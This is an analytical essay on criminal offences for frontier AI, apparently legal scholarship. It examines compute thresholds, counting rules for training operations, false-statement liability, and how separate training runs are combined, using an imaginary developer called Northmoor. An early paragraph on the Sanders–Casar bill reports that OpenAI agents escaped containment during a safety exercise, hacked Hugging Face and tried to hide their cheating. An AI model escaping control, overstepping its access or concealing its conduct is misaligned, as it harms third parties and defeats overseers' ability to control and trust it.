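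The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Existing models may already be able to deceive humans. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide their cheating. A prosecutor could call that deception, but a defence lawyer could answer that the word must mean something narrower, because almost any chatbot can produce a false statement that someone believes.

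The Supreme Court might still uphold such a law under *Johnson*, since a jury would be judging one actual model. But engineers would have trouble telling, before training starts, whether the resulting model will be illegal. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize the use of compute but accept this point about notice. They want clear criteria for deciding which models a law covers, and they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

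The law of attempts could let prosecutors enforce a capability offence before anyone has finished building a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, and in American law an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Intention would be easier to prove against a company that declares its goal, as Safe Superintelligence does in its name. A more discreet company could say that it was building a coding assistant, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. Loose use of the word "superintelligence" would also make evidence of intention harder to interpret. Roll Call reports that President Trump now prefers to use the word for AI in general.

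The sponsors relied on training compute as well as capability. Their bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which, according to Stan, the section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

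The pause comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to making a compute threshold an element of a crime. Sanders and Casar applied the 20-year maximum to violations of "the pauses and prohibitions", without limiting it to superintelligence. If a court applied that penalty to someone who developed an advanced system during the pause, 10^25 operations would be an element of the crime, and no emergency order would have warned the developer beforehand. A number makes sense for a pause that starts before the new department exists, because no officials would be there to test models and decide which ones were advanced. But Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, which suggests that the pause could cover a lot of ordinary commercial work.

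### Defining the crime by output or harm

British legislators considered a different approach in 2026. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed offences for creating or supplying unsafe chatbots, and the Lords added them to the Crime and Policing Bill on 18 March. According to a law firm's summary, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the offence for adult users concerned content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, serious violence or bullying. The maximum sentence was five years. Lord Clement-Jones, a co-sponsor, said the proposals were "strict offences" that would make senior executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*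 (2026).

Compute would play no part in such a trial. Jurors could read what the chatbot wrote and decide whether it fell into a forbidden category. The offence would cover a small model that encouraged a child to commit suicide, but not a very large one that never did so. This suits the harm the peers had in mind, because the danger of a companion chatbot depends much more on its design and users than on the scale of its training.

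The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services, by taking a power to amend it by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from AI. The Lords agreed to this power as part of a wider package (House of Commons Library), but Kidron objected that it was very broad and lacked substance (Parallel Parliament). On 14 April the House of Commons rejected the proposal to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on their amendments. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, apparently without the offences, since in June RPC was still describing them as a proposed amendment to the Act.

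Prosecutors can sometimes pursue harmful outputs without a new offence. After a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to RPC, Florida prosecutors issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI and began investigating whether it could be criminally liable for information the gunman got from its platform. That investigation does not depend on how much compute OpenAI used.

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) against defining the crime by the harm it causes, because the law needs to prevent that harm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) If a law forbids only what leads to human extinction, nobody will be left to enforce it after a violation. Hernandez wants clear thresholds and strict liability for risky steps that come before the harm,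 and cites export controls and health and safety law as precedents. She considers nuclear treaties a success because they banned concrete precursors. But she does not show that training with 10^26 operations, or any other number, is the right precursor to ban for AI.

The British amendments partly answer her objection, because they would also have punished anyone who supplied a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. An inspector could enforce that rule before a chatbot harmed anyone. The rule needed no compute threshold because the amendments covered a kind of product offered to the public. A similar rule for training would have to exclude students and small businesses, whose experiments nobody wants to inspect, and compute is the easiest way to do that.

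### Punishing lies to the regulator

A legislature can leave both danger and compute out of the offence and punish dishonesty instead. For example, the 5 June 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign.

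A developer could avoid many of those requirements by determining, before training, that its model would not have or come close to having a hazardous capability. It then had to certify the basis for that determination, again under penalty of perjury. If it had made a good-faith error, it could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other requirements.

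Perjury in California requires a person to state as true something material that they know to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. A company that sincerely misjudged its model would therefore not have committed perjury, but an officer who certified that it had a shutdown procedure, knowing it had none, could have gone to prison. Most people would recognise such a lie as wrong without knowing anything about AI, and the evidence would be emails and internal documents of the kind juries see in ordinary fraud trials.

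Federal law already has a general offence of this type, in section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code. It punishes knowing and wilful false statements that are material to a matter within federal jurisdiction, usually with up to five years in prison. It would not ordinarily cover a report filed only with a state agency, and most reports required by the current state laws go to state agencies.

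Suppose a federal agency asks Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, for its training total. Northmoor answers 0.9 × 10^26, although its managers have seen an internal count of 1.05 × 10^26. The prosecution would have to prove that the answer was false, and the defence could argue that the internal count was mistaken and that 0.9 × 10^26 happened to be right. The agency would do better to ask what total appears in the company's own records. The prosecution could then use those records to prove the lie, and the jury would not need to decide how many operations the chips had performed.

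The threshold would still matter at trial because the false statement must be material, meaning that it could naturally affect the agency's decision. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) that the jury must decide materiality too. Northmoor's answer would be material if the agency supervised only models above 10^26, because the lie would have taken the company outside the agency's supervision. The jury would need to know the threshold but would not need to find that Northmoor had crossed it.

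A developer that stays silent is harder to punish. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court reversed convictions for concealing facts from government officials because the defendant had no legal duty to disclose them. By the same reasoning, a developer that never contacts the agency is not guilty of concealment unless the law requires it to report. The law must say which developers have to report, and it will probably do so with a compute threshold. If failing to report is itself a crime, the threshold becomes an element of that crime.

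Legislators could reduce this difficulty by setting the reporting threshold far below the level that worries them. If developers had to report at 10^25 operations, Northmoor would have exceeded the threshold by more than a factor of ten, and a 5 percent disagreement between experts would make no difference. More developers would have to file reports, but filing a report is a much smaller burden than stopping work. Cases close to 10^25 would still arise, and prosecutors could leave most of them to civil penalties.

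A law against false statements gives nobody the power to stop a company that accurately reports it is about to train a superintelligence. Officials would need a separate power to refuse permission or order a halt, backed by a penalty for disobedience. People who think one training run could kill everyone would regard a false-statement offence as useful support for that power but inadequate on its own.

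### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to companies instead of models. It would identify large frontier developers by a feature of the business, such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models, and that a rule about one model's training compute can miss this. The American state laws already take this approach in part, through their revenue test.

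Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about regulation, but their idea would help with the gap in a false-statement law. The law could require every company that spends above a set amount to report, whatever it is training. At trial, the prosecution would use the company's accounts, which it has to keep anyway, to prove that the law covered it. The largest developers spend so much that few could plausibly deny being covered. The prosecution would need to count operations only if the lie was about compute.

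This approach replaces one number with another, and a company close to the spending limit could dispute its accounts just as Northmoor disputed its operations. It could also divide its work among affiliates unless the law counted their spending together. Unlike a revenue limit, a spending limit could cover a new company that raises and spends billions of dollars before it sells anything. Neither limit would cover a smaller group that obtained a leading model's weights and continued training it cheaply. A ban or licensing offence that counted the original training could cover that group, provided the law specified whose operations to include in the total.

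## Which operations count and how they are totalled

Developers calculate the total number of operations in a training run from either the design of the model or the hardware that trained it. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both methods for applying the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A legislature that made 10^26 operations an element of an offence would need similar rules, and would also have to decide which of the many computations in a modern training project count towards the total.

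### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer runs the text forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore roughly

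C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission applies this to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

The method needs only the model's specifications and a log of how much data went through it. Developers have this information, and it is usually exact, but companies treat it as a trade secret, so outsiders often have none of it.

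The formula can give a total that is too high or too low. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. If such a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 400 billion for each token, an investigator who puts the larger number into the formula will get a total five times too high.

The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For a standard design, attention increases the total by a fraction of about n / (12 × w), where n is the length of the training passages in tokens and w is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. With a width of 16,000, attention adds about 4 percent for passages of 8,000 tokens and about 67 percent for passages of 128,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long passages could therefore be well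 over a threshold even if the simple formula gave a total below it.

A footnote in the Commission's annex addresses this by accepting the formula if the model has many more *parameters* than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. "Parameters" is apparently a mistake for "width". As written, the condition for a passage of 128,000 tokens is that the model has many more than about 11,000 parameters, which is true of every modern language model. The mistake matters little in guidance that lets developers choose their own method. If a legislature copied it into the definition of a crime, the defence could hold the prosecution to a formula whose result is two-fifths too low for some models.

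### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in useful training work. The Commission's example is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 10^23 operations.

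An investigator can often get the first three quantities without the developer's help, from purchase records, cloud-computing bills and the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to establish, because chips spend much of their time idle while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and the amount of idle time depends on the engineers' skill. When Epoch AI analysed what has driven the growth of training compute, it left utilisation out of its results, partly because it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

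The "GPU utilisation" on an engineer's monitoring screen is usually the share of time in which the chip was doing anything. It can be over 90 percent while the chip performs only 40 percent of the arithmetic it is capable of. In the Commission's annex, the fourth quantity is "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", and someone who used the monitoring figure instead of the share of arithmetic capacity could more than double the total.

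The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, prefers to calculate compute from the model when precision matters. Its *Measuring Training Compute* suggests that firms might begin with the hardware calculation to find which models merit closer study. It describes that calculation as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and does not mention utilisation, so the result is an upper limit. An investigator can drop the case if that limit is below 10^26 operations.

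### A model whose guilt depends on the definition

Suppose that Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, trains a second model. It uses 4 × 10^11 parameters for each token and trains on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. This first large run, called pretraining, takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations.

Northmoor then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful answers more likely. It has also used 1 × 10^25 to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model. With pretraining, the total is 1.14 × 10^26. Even if the two sides agree on all these facts, they could disagree about guilt because it depends on which operations the offence counts. Northmoor is 16 percent below the threshold and has committed no crime if only pretraining counts, but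 it is 14 percent above if all three count.

The prosecution could instead calculate the total from the hardware. Northmoor used 40,000 chips for 80 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would have performed 2.76 × 10^26 operations. At 38 percent utilisation the total is 1.05 × 10^26, and at 36 percent it is 0.995 × 10^26. The total reaches the threshold at 36.2 percent utilisation, and it matches the 1.14 × 10^26 calculated from the model at about 41 percent. An expert who knew only which chips were used and for how long would have no good way to choose among these numbers.

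### What the Commission and the industry count

Recital 111 of the AI Act says that cumulative training compute covers activities intended to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". In an annex, the Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It considered a complete list of activities impossible because methods change too fast. For models that do not pose systemic risk, the same annex defines training compute more narrowly, as only the compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters.

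Operations on numbers stored with fewer bits take less work. Developers once stored most numbers in training with 32 or 16 bits and now often use 8, which lets many chips work about twice as fast. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum does so because it considers that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Under this rule, switching to 8-bit numbers does not change the total calculated from the model. But the hardware calculation has to use the chip's peak speed for the format the developer used, and a run that mixed formats needs records of which was used when. American export controls on chips multiply speed by the number of bits, and lawmakers could weight operations in a similar way.

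Skipped zeros affect the peak speed as well. Because multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications in a block if the developer has arranged the zeros in a set pattern. Nvidia's data sheets therefore list a second peak speed, twice the ordinary one. Most training does not use this feature. An expert who used the higher speed by mistake would calculate Northmoor's total as 2.1 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26. Neither the Commission's rules on counting nor the Forum's principles cover skipped zeros. The natural answer is that an operation the chip never performed does not count, and the export rules likewise use the speed without skipping.

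In recomputation, by contrast, the chip does perform the operations, but only to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. If Northmoor recalculated all of them, each token would need a second forward pass. That would raise the count from six operations per parameter to eight and bring pretraining alone to 1.12 × 10^26. The Commission and the Forum both exclude these operations. Experts must also check whether a reported utilisation rate includes them, since engineers publish it both ways. A run reported at 36 percent without recomputation could be reported at 48 percent with it, and using the higher rate would raise the total from 0.995 × 10^26 to 1.33 × 10^26.

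In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text that it writes itself. Writing a token takes a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. If Northmoor trained once on everything the model wrote, the writing used a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute, or 0.5 × 10^25 operations. The Commission does not explicitly mention the compute used for writing, but its general rule almost certainly includes it, because the model could not have learned from answers that it never produced. The Commission explicitly lets providers leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the answers.

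If synthetic data are not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate them, including samples it rejected. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. But it need not count failed data-generation experiments whose results it discarded. If Northmoor kept one sample in a hundred from a batch, the rest might be classed as rejected samples or the batch as a failed experiment, and the choice could greatly change the total.

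The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. That is sensible for a company that downloads a dataset, but Northmoor could have reduced its total from 1.14 × 10^26 to 1.04 × 10^26 by posting its own synthetic data online. A criminal statute would need to specify when the data had to be public and whether the exclusion covers data that the developer published itself.

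| What the definition includes | Total for Northmoor's second model | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.84 × 10^26 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, without writing the answers | 0.99 × 10^26 | No |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus private synthetic data | 1.14 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus full recomputation during pretraining | 1.42 × 10^26 | Yes |

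The Commission's method gives 1.14 × 10^26 if the synthetic data stayed private. The Forum's principles do not mention synthetic data, so a company following them could defend either 1.04 × 10^26 or 1.14 × 10^26. The principles also allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, such as ignoring some of the smaller calculations inside the model. This allowance is just enough to bring a total of 1.04 × 10^26 below the threshold.

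Epoch AI estimates models' training compute from outside, using whatever their developers have published, and is concerned that the usual totals are too low. According to its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so a dispute about the rest could rarely matter. Developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, reward models (which score answers), reinforcement learning and distillation, and rules often leave this compute out. In Northmoor's case, pretraining is 74 percent of the largest total that the Commission would count. As pretraining's share falls, the definition of training compute will matter more than its measurement in a growing number of cases.

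The Commission lets a provider use any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. If Northmoor reported 1.14 × 10^26, the true total could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.48 × 10^26 and the report would still be acceptable. The Commission explains this margin by noting that providers may have to estimate before training is complete, and it expects them to write down their assumptions. It gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But a fine under the Act punishes a provider for failing in its duties, and a provider that estimated honestly and notified the Commission is unlikely to be fined for being 20 percent out. A jury deciding whether a defendant crossed a criminal threshold cannot apply the same 30 percent margin.

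### What "integer or floating-point operations" means

American legislators did not adopt any of these counting rules. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on emergency orders, follows the state laws in counting "integer or floating-point operations" and covers a model "trained using" more than 10^26 of them. The total includes "computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, does not elaborate on what counts as an operation. Section 3 of the bill lets officials define a substantial modification but does not expressly let them write counting rules.

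Integers are whole numbers. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and most training uses them. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so it may not cover a developer that trains with integers. The American phrase includes integer operations and so covers that developer, but it creates a small problem. Chips also use integer arithmetic for supporting tasks, such as working out where in memory to find the next number, and a literal reading of the statute might count those operations even though neither standard method does.

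A larger problem is what counts as one operation. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single instruction. Engineers count that as two operations, and the six in the formula depends on that convention. If a court counted it as one, Northmoor's total would fall from 1.14 × 10^26 to 0.57 × 10^26. An argument for counting it as one would probably fail. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), an equal-pay case, the Supreme Court interpreted a technical term the way industry used it, and AI engineers uniformly count two. Federal export rules for chips also count a combined multiplication and addition as two.

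Northmoor almost certainly could not have the whole offence struck down as vague. Unless free speech is at stake, courts generally ask whether a law was too vague for the facts of the defendant's own case. A company that used 5 × 10^26 operations would be over the threshold even if the court halved its total, and it could not object that the law is unclear for others. Northmoor would have a stronger argument over its second model, but its complaint is that the statute might refer to any of several totals, each of which an expert could calculate. A judge would decide which total the legislature meant and tell the jury which operations to count, and the jury would then decide how many there were.

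### The weight of the paper

The closest precedent is *Chapman v. United States* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that blotter paper carrying LSD counts towards the weight used in sentencing. Three men had sold 1,000 doses on ten sheets of the paper. Federal law set a minimum of five years in prison for selling more than a gram of any "mixture or substance" containing a detectable amount of LSD. The LSD alone weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams.

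The men had pointed out that the result bore little relation to guilt. A wholesaler with 19,999 pure doses would escape the minimum sentence, while a small dealer with one dose on a sugar cube would not. Under the sentencing guidelines of the time, which also counted the carrier, 100 pure doses meant 10 to 16 months in prison and 100 doses on sugar cubes meant 188 to 235 months. The majority replied that Congress had deliberately punished dealers by the total quantity they sold, diluted or not. For PCP and methamphetamine, Congress had set separate thresholds for the pure drug and for mixtures, so it knew how to single out the pure drug. Congress could also reasonably have wanted to avoid disputes over how much pure LSD a sheet contained.

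The statute did not define "mixture", so the Court used the dictionary. The definition, as given in the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus, covers components that are thoroughly mingled but still separate. LSD soaked into paper met this definition, but LSD in a glass vial or a car did not, because the drug is easy to distinguish from its container. Justice Stevens, dissenting, found the word far from clear and wrote that he would not call a used blotter a mixture of ink and paper.

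*Chapman* suggests that the Constitution does not require a legislature defining a compute offence to count only the operations that make a model dangerous. Congress could count every operation the chips performed during training, including recomputation done to save memory, if only to spare juries an argument about which operations were useful. A prosecutor could argue that Congress has done so, because a model whose training took 1.12 × 10^26 operations, including recomputation, was "trained using" that many.

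The comparison is weaker when it comes to statutory wording. The drug law expressly covered a mixture containing only a detectable amount of LSD, so courts had to include inert material. No American compute law has similar wording for recomputed steps. The defence could argue that engineers leave these steps out when they report training compute, and that legislators adopted this convention along with the engineers' unit. Tests of a finished model and abandoned experiments look more like the vial, because they accompany the training but are easy to separate from it.

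The aftermath of *Chapman* shows the risk of relying on an agency to repair the definition later. In 1993 the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines, told judges to treat each dose of LSD on a carrier as 0.4 milligrams. The Commission explained, in a passage an appeals court quoted in *United States v. Robert James Stoneking*, that a pure dose was 0.05 milligrams and that the higher figure gave the carrier some weight, partly out of respect for *Chapman*. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the new figure applied to the guidelines but that judges still had to weigh the carrier when applying the statutory minimum. The Supreme Court agreed in *Neal v. United States* (1996). The sheets in *Chapman* would therefore have weighed 0.4 grams under the guidelines and 5.7 grams under the statute. Similarly, if an American agency published counting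 rules like the European Commission's without statutory power to make them binding, a court could decide that the words of the offence meant something else.

### When doubt favours the defendant

Northmoor would also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts read a doubtful criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Court rejected a lenity argument in *Chapman*, saying that lenity applies only where there is a "grievous ambiguity or uncertainty" and that it saw none.

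Defendants have won a similar argument about gross and net amounts. Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana and paid his runners and winners from the takings. The government charged him with laundering the "proceeds" of gambling, which the statute did not define. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), four justices said that the word could mean either total receipts or profits, and that lenity required them to choose profits. Justice Stevens provided the fifth vote on narrower grounds. The payments were expenses, not profits, so the laundering convictions were set aside. Congress responded the next year by defining proceeds to include gross receipts.

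Lenity helps Northmoor more on some items than on others. The operations used to generate answers for reinforcement learning should count, since the statutory definition names reinforcement learning and the model has to answer before it can learn from the result. Including them brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26 operations. Low-precision operations also count, because the wording does not distinguish between levels of precision. The prosecution cannot count multiplications that the chips skipped.

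Recomputation and synthetic data are harder to classify. Recomputed steps fit the ordinary meaning of the words, but the industry usually leaves them out. For synthetic data, the prosecution would argue that generating text to train a model is "computing for" the training run. The defence would answer that the definition lists kinds of training but not data preparation, and that European legislators mentioned synthetic data when they wanted it included. Both readings are reasonable, and a court might well apply the rule of lenity. If it did, Northmoor's second model would still exceed the threshold, but by only 4 percent, and the company would then dispute the measurement.

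State courts might approach the question differently, because the penal codes of California and New York both require judges to read their provisions fairly rather than strictly. California's courts still favour the defendant when two interpretations are about equally convincing, so that rule would matter there for synthetic data but probably not for much else.

### Making the formula the element

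A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by writing the counting method into the offence. Drink-driving law changed in a similar way. Early limits referred to alcohol in the blood, but police usually tested breath, and defendants challenged the conversion from one to the other. Many states then rewrote the offence to prohibit driving with a stated amount of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, so prosecutors no longer had to prove the blood level.

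A compute offence could work in the same way. The statute might define the total as six operations per parameter used per token trained on, plus two per parameter per token of text that the developer generated for training. It could state that recomputation does not count, and specify whether published data do. The definition would not depend on utilisation, so the jury would need to find only the number of parameters and tokens. Northmoor's total would be 1.14 × 10^26 by law, even if its chips had actually performed slightly more or fewer operations.

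The formula leaves two difficulties. First, an investigator without the developer's records would still have to infer the parameters and tokens from the hardware, so utilisation would again be needed as evidence. Second, the formula suits today's models. If developers adopted a design that learned with far fewer operations per parameter, or reused the same parameters many times for each token, the statutory total would diverge from the real one until the legislature changed the formula. The European Commission can revise its annex when that happens, but a criminal court would have to apply the old formula to anyone who trained a model while it was in force.

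## When separate training runs are added together

An AI model is usually the product of many training runs. Its developer tries small versions, abandons some attempts, does one large base run, and then improves the result with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, sometimes for years. Other companies may download the model's parameters and train them further. If a legislature made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to decide which of these runs to add together. Training a model whose largest run was under the limit could still be a crime if a court counted every run that had shaped the parameters.

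Abandoned attempts are the easiest to deal with. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer leave out experiments that improved the model only through what the staff learned from them. Earlier training does count if the developer reuses its product, for example by starting a new run from an old model's parameters or by averaging the parameters of several models. Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, abandons a run after 3 × 10^25 operations. Those operations count towards the new model if its training starts from the abandoned parameters, but not if it starts from random numbers.

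### How the rules are worded

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material change the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The New York State Legislature used almost the same words. Neither state sets a time limit. The preceding model need not be the developer's own, so a company that modifies someone else's model apparently has to include the original run.

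The wording leaves a gap when a model passes through three companies. Suppose the first does the original training run, the second modifies the model heavily and the third modifies it slightly. On a literal reading, the third company's total includes the original run and its own small modification but omits the second company's modification.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on emergency orders, replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. This definition works for the bill's reporting duties but poorly in a rule for counting operations. A developer that resumed the base run of an unreleased model would not be changing how the model is deployed, so it could argue that the extra training was neither fine-tuning nor a substantial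 modification.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill measured the compute used in a system's final training run. Engineers usually use this phrase for the run that produces the released model, not the experiments before it. A court would have to decide whether the phrase includes later fine-tuning. Read literally, it could even mean only the very last run, which is often much smaller than the base run.

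California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis of one version, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (SD 1909, 2025) uses the same two compute figures. The lower figure mainly determines who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. A company that fine-tunes a covered model with at least that much compute becomes the developer of a new covered model, while a copy fine-tuned with less is only a "derivative" of the original.

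The Massachusetts bill seems to contain a copying error. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* includes, as one kind of derivative, a copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". The Massachusetts bill has "related to fine-tuning", so, read literally, it makes a heavily fine-tuned copy both a derivative and a covered model in its own right.

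Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar that most fine-tuning will not reach, and notes that the guidelines are not binding.

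Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a lower proportion, counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. President Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, and they feared that developers would train a model below the threshold and then improve it without reporting it. They chose 15 percent because they found that performance rises by about 2 percent, a statistically significant amount, when fine-tuning uses 14.4 percent of the original compute. That finding is a reasonable basis for a reporting rule but a weak one for a crime, because their own chart shows three families of models that improved on tests after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original compute.

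### Two companies and one model

Suppose Company A trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the parameters. Company B, which is unconnected with A, downloads them and trains the model with another 4 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but each company knows only its own share. In this example, training a covered model without a licence is a crime, neither company has a licence, and the model meets any cost condition. The table applies each rule with a main threshold of 10^26 operations so that the rules can be compared.

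| Counting rule | Company A | Company B | When the offence is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and New York | Not guilty | Not guilty if the crime applies to a "frontier developer"; guilty if it applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model" | If guilty, when B passes 3 × 10^25 |
| FRONTIER Act | Not guilty | Unclear | If guilty, when B passes 3 × 10^25 |
| Final training run | Not guilty | Not guilty | Never |
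| SB 1047 and Massachusetts | Not guilty | Not guilty | Never |
| European Commission's one-third test | Not guilty | Guilty | When B passes 3 × 10^25 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent | Not guilty | Guilty | When B passes 3 × 10^25 |

Company A is not guilty under any of these rules, because its own training stopped below the threshold and none of the rules counts an unrelated party's later training against it. The rules lead to different results for Company B.

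Under SB 53, the model is a frontier model because its total exceeds 10^26. But a "frontier developer" is a person who trains such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on it. Company B used 4 × 10^25. California's definitions therefore allow a frontier model that has no frontier developer, and whether an offence covers B depends on which of the two terms the legislature uses in it. The House bill's definition of a developer is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could mean the entity's own computing or everything that went into the model. A court might well resolve the doubt in B's favour.

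The result under SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill is odd. Company B used more than 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but that threshold applies only when the original model is already covered, and A's model was not. B would have been the developer of a covered model if A had used 1.01 × 10^26 operations and B had added 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.31 × 10^26. If A had used 9.9 × 10^25 and B had added 9 × 10^25, B could have argued that it was not, even though the total would have been higher, at 1.89 × 10^26.

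The European test covers B because 4 is 57 percent of 7, and because the Commission counts the training behind any parameters that a developer builds on. Under the real European threshold of 10^25, A would already have been the provider of a model with systemic risk, and B would have become the provider of another. But if A had used 8 × 10^24 operations and B had added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would have been above 10^25, while B's addition would have been only 31 percent of what A used. Neither company would then have been responsible for the combined model, unless the Commission departed from its indicative figure.

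Legislators could avoid some of these results by referring only to the model. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, covered certain models trained with a "total quantity of compute power" above 10^26 operations. "Total" most naturally includes the compute used by both companies.

Company B may have no way of knowing that it is near the threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a draft of the bill that sought to address this. It required developers to give those who fine-tuned their models enough information to tell whether they had reached that draft's threshold, which was apparently a quarter of the original compute. Whether B could be convicted without this information depends on the mental element of the offence.

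### When the offence is complete

If Company B's run lasts 40 days at a steady pace, the total passes 10^26 at the end of the thirtieth day. If investigators stopped the run on day 25, B would not have completed the offence, though prosecutors could consider a charge of attempt. The limitation period, which is five years for most federal crimes, also starts on the day the total passes 10^26.

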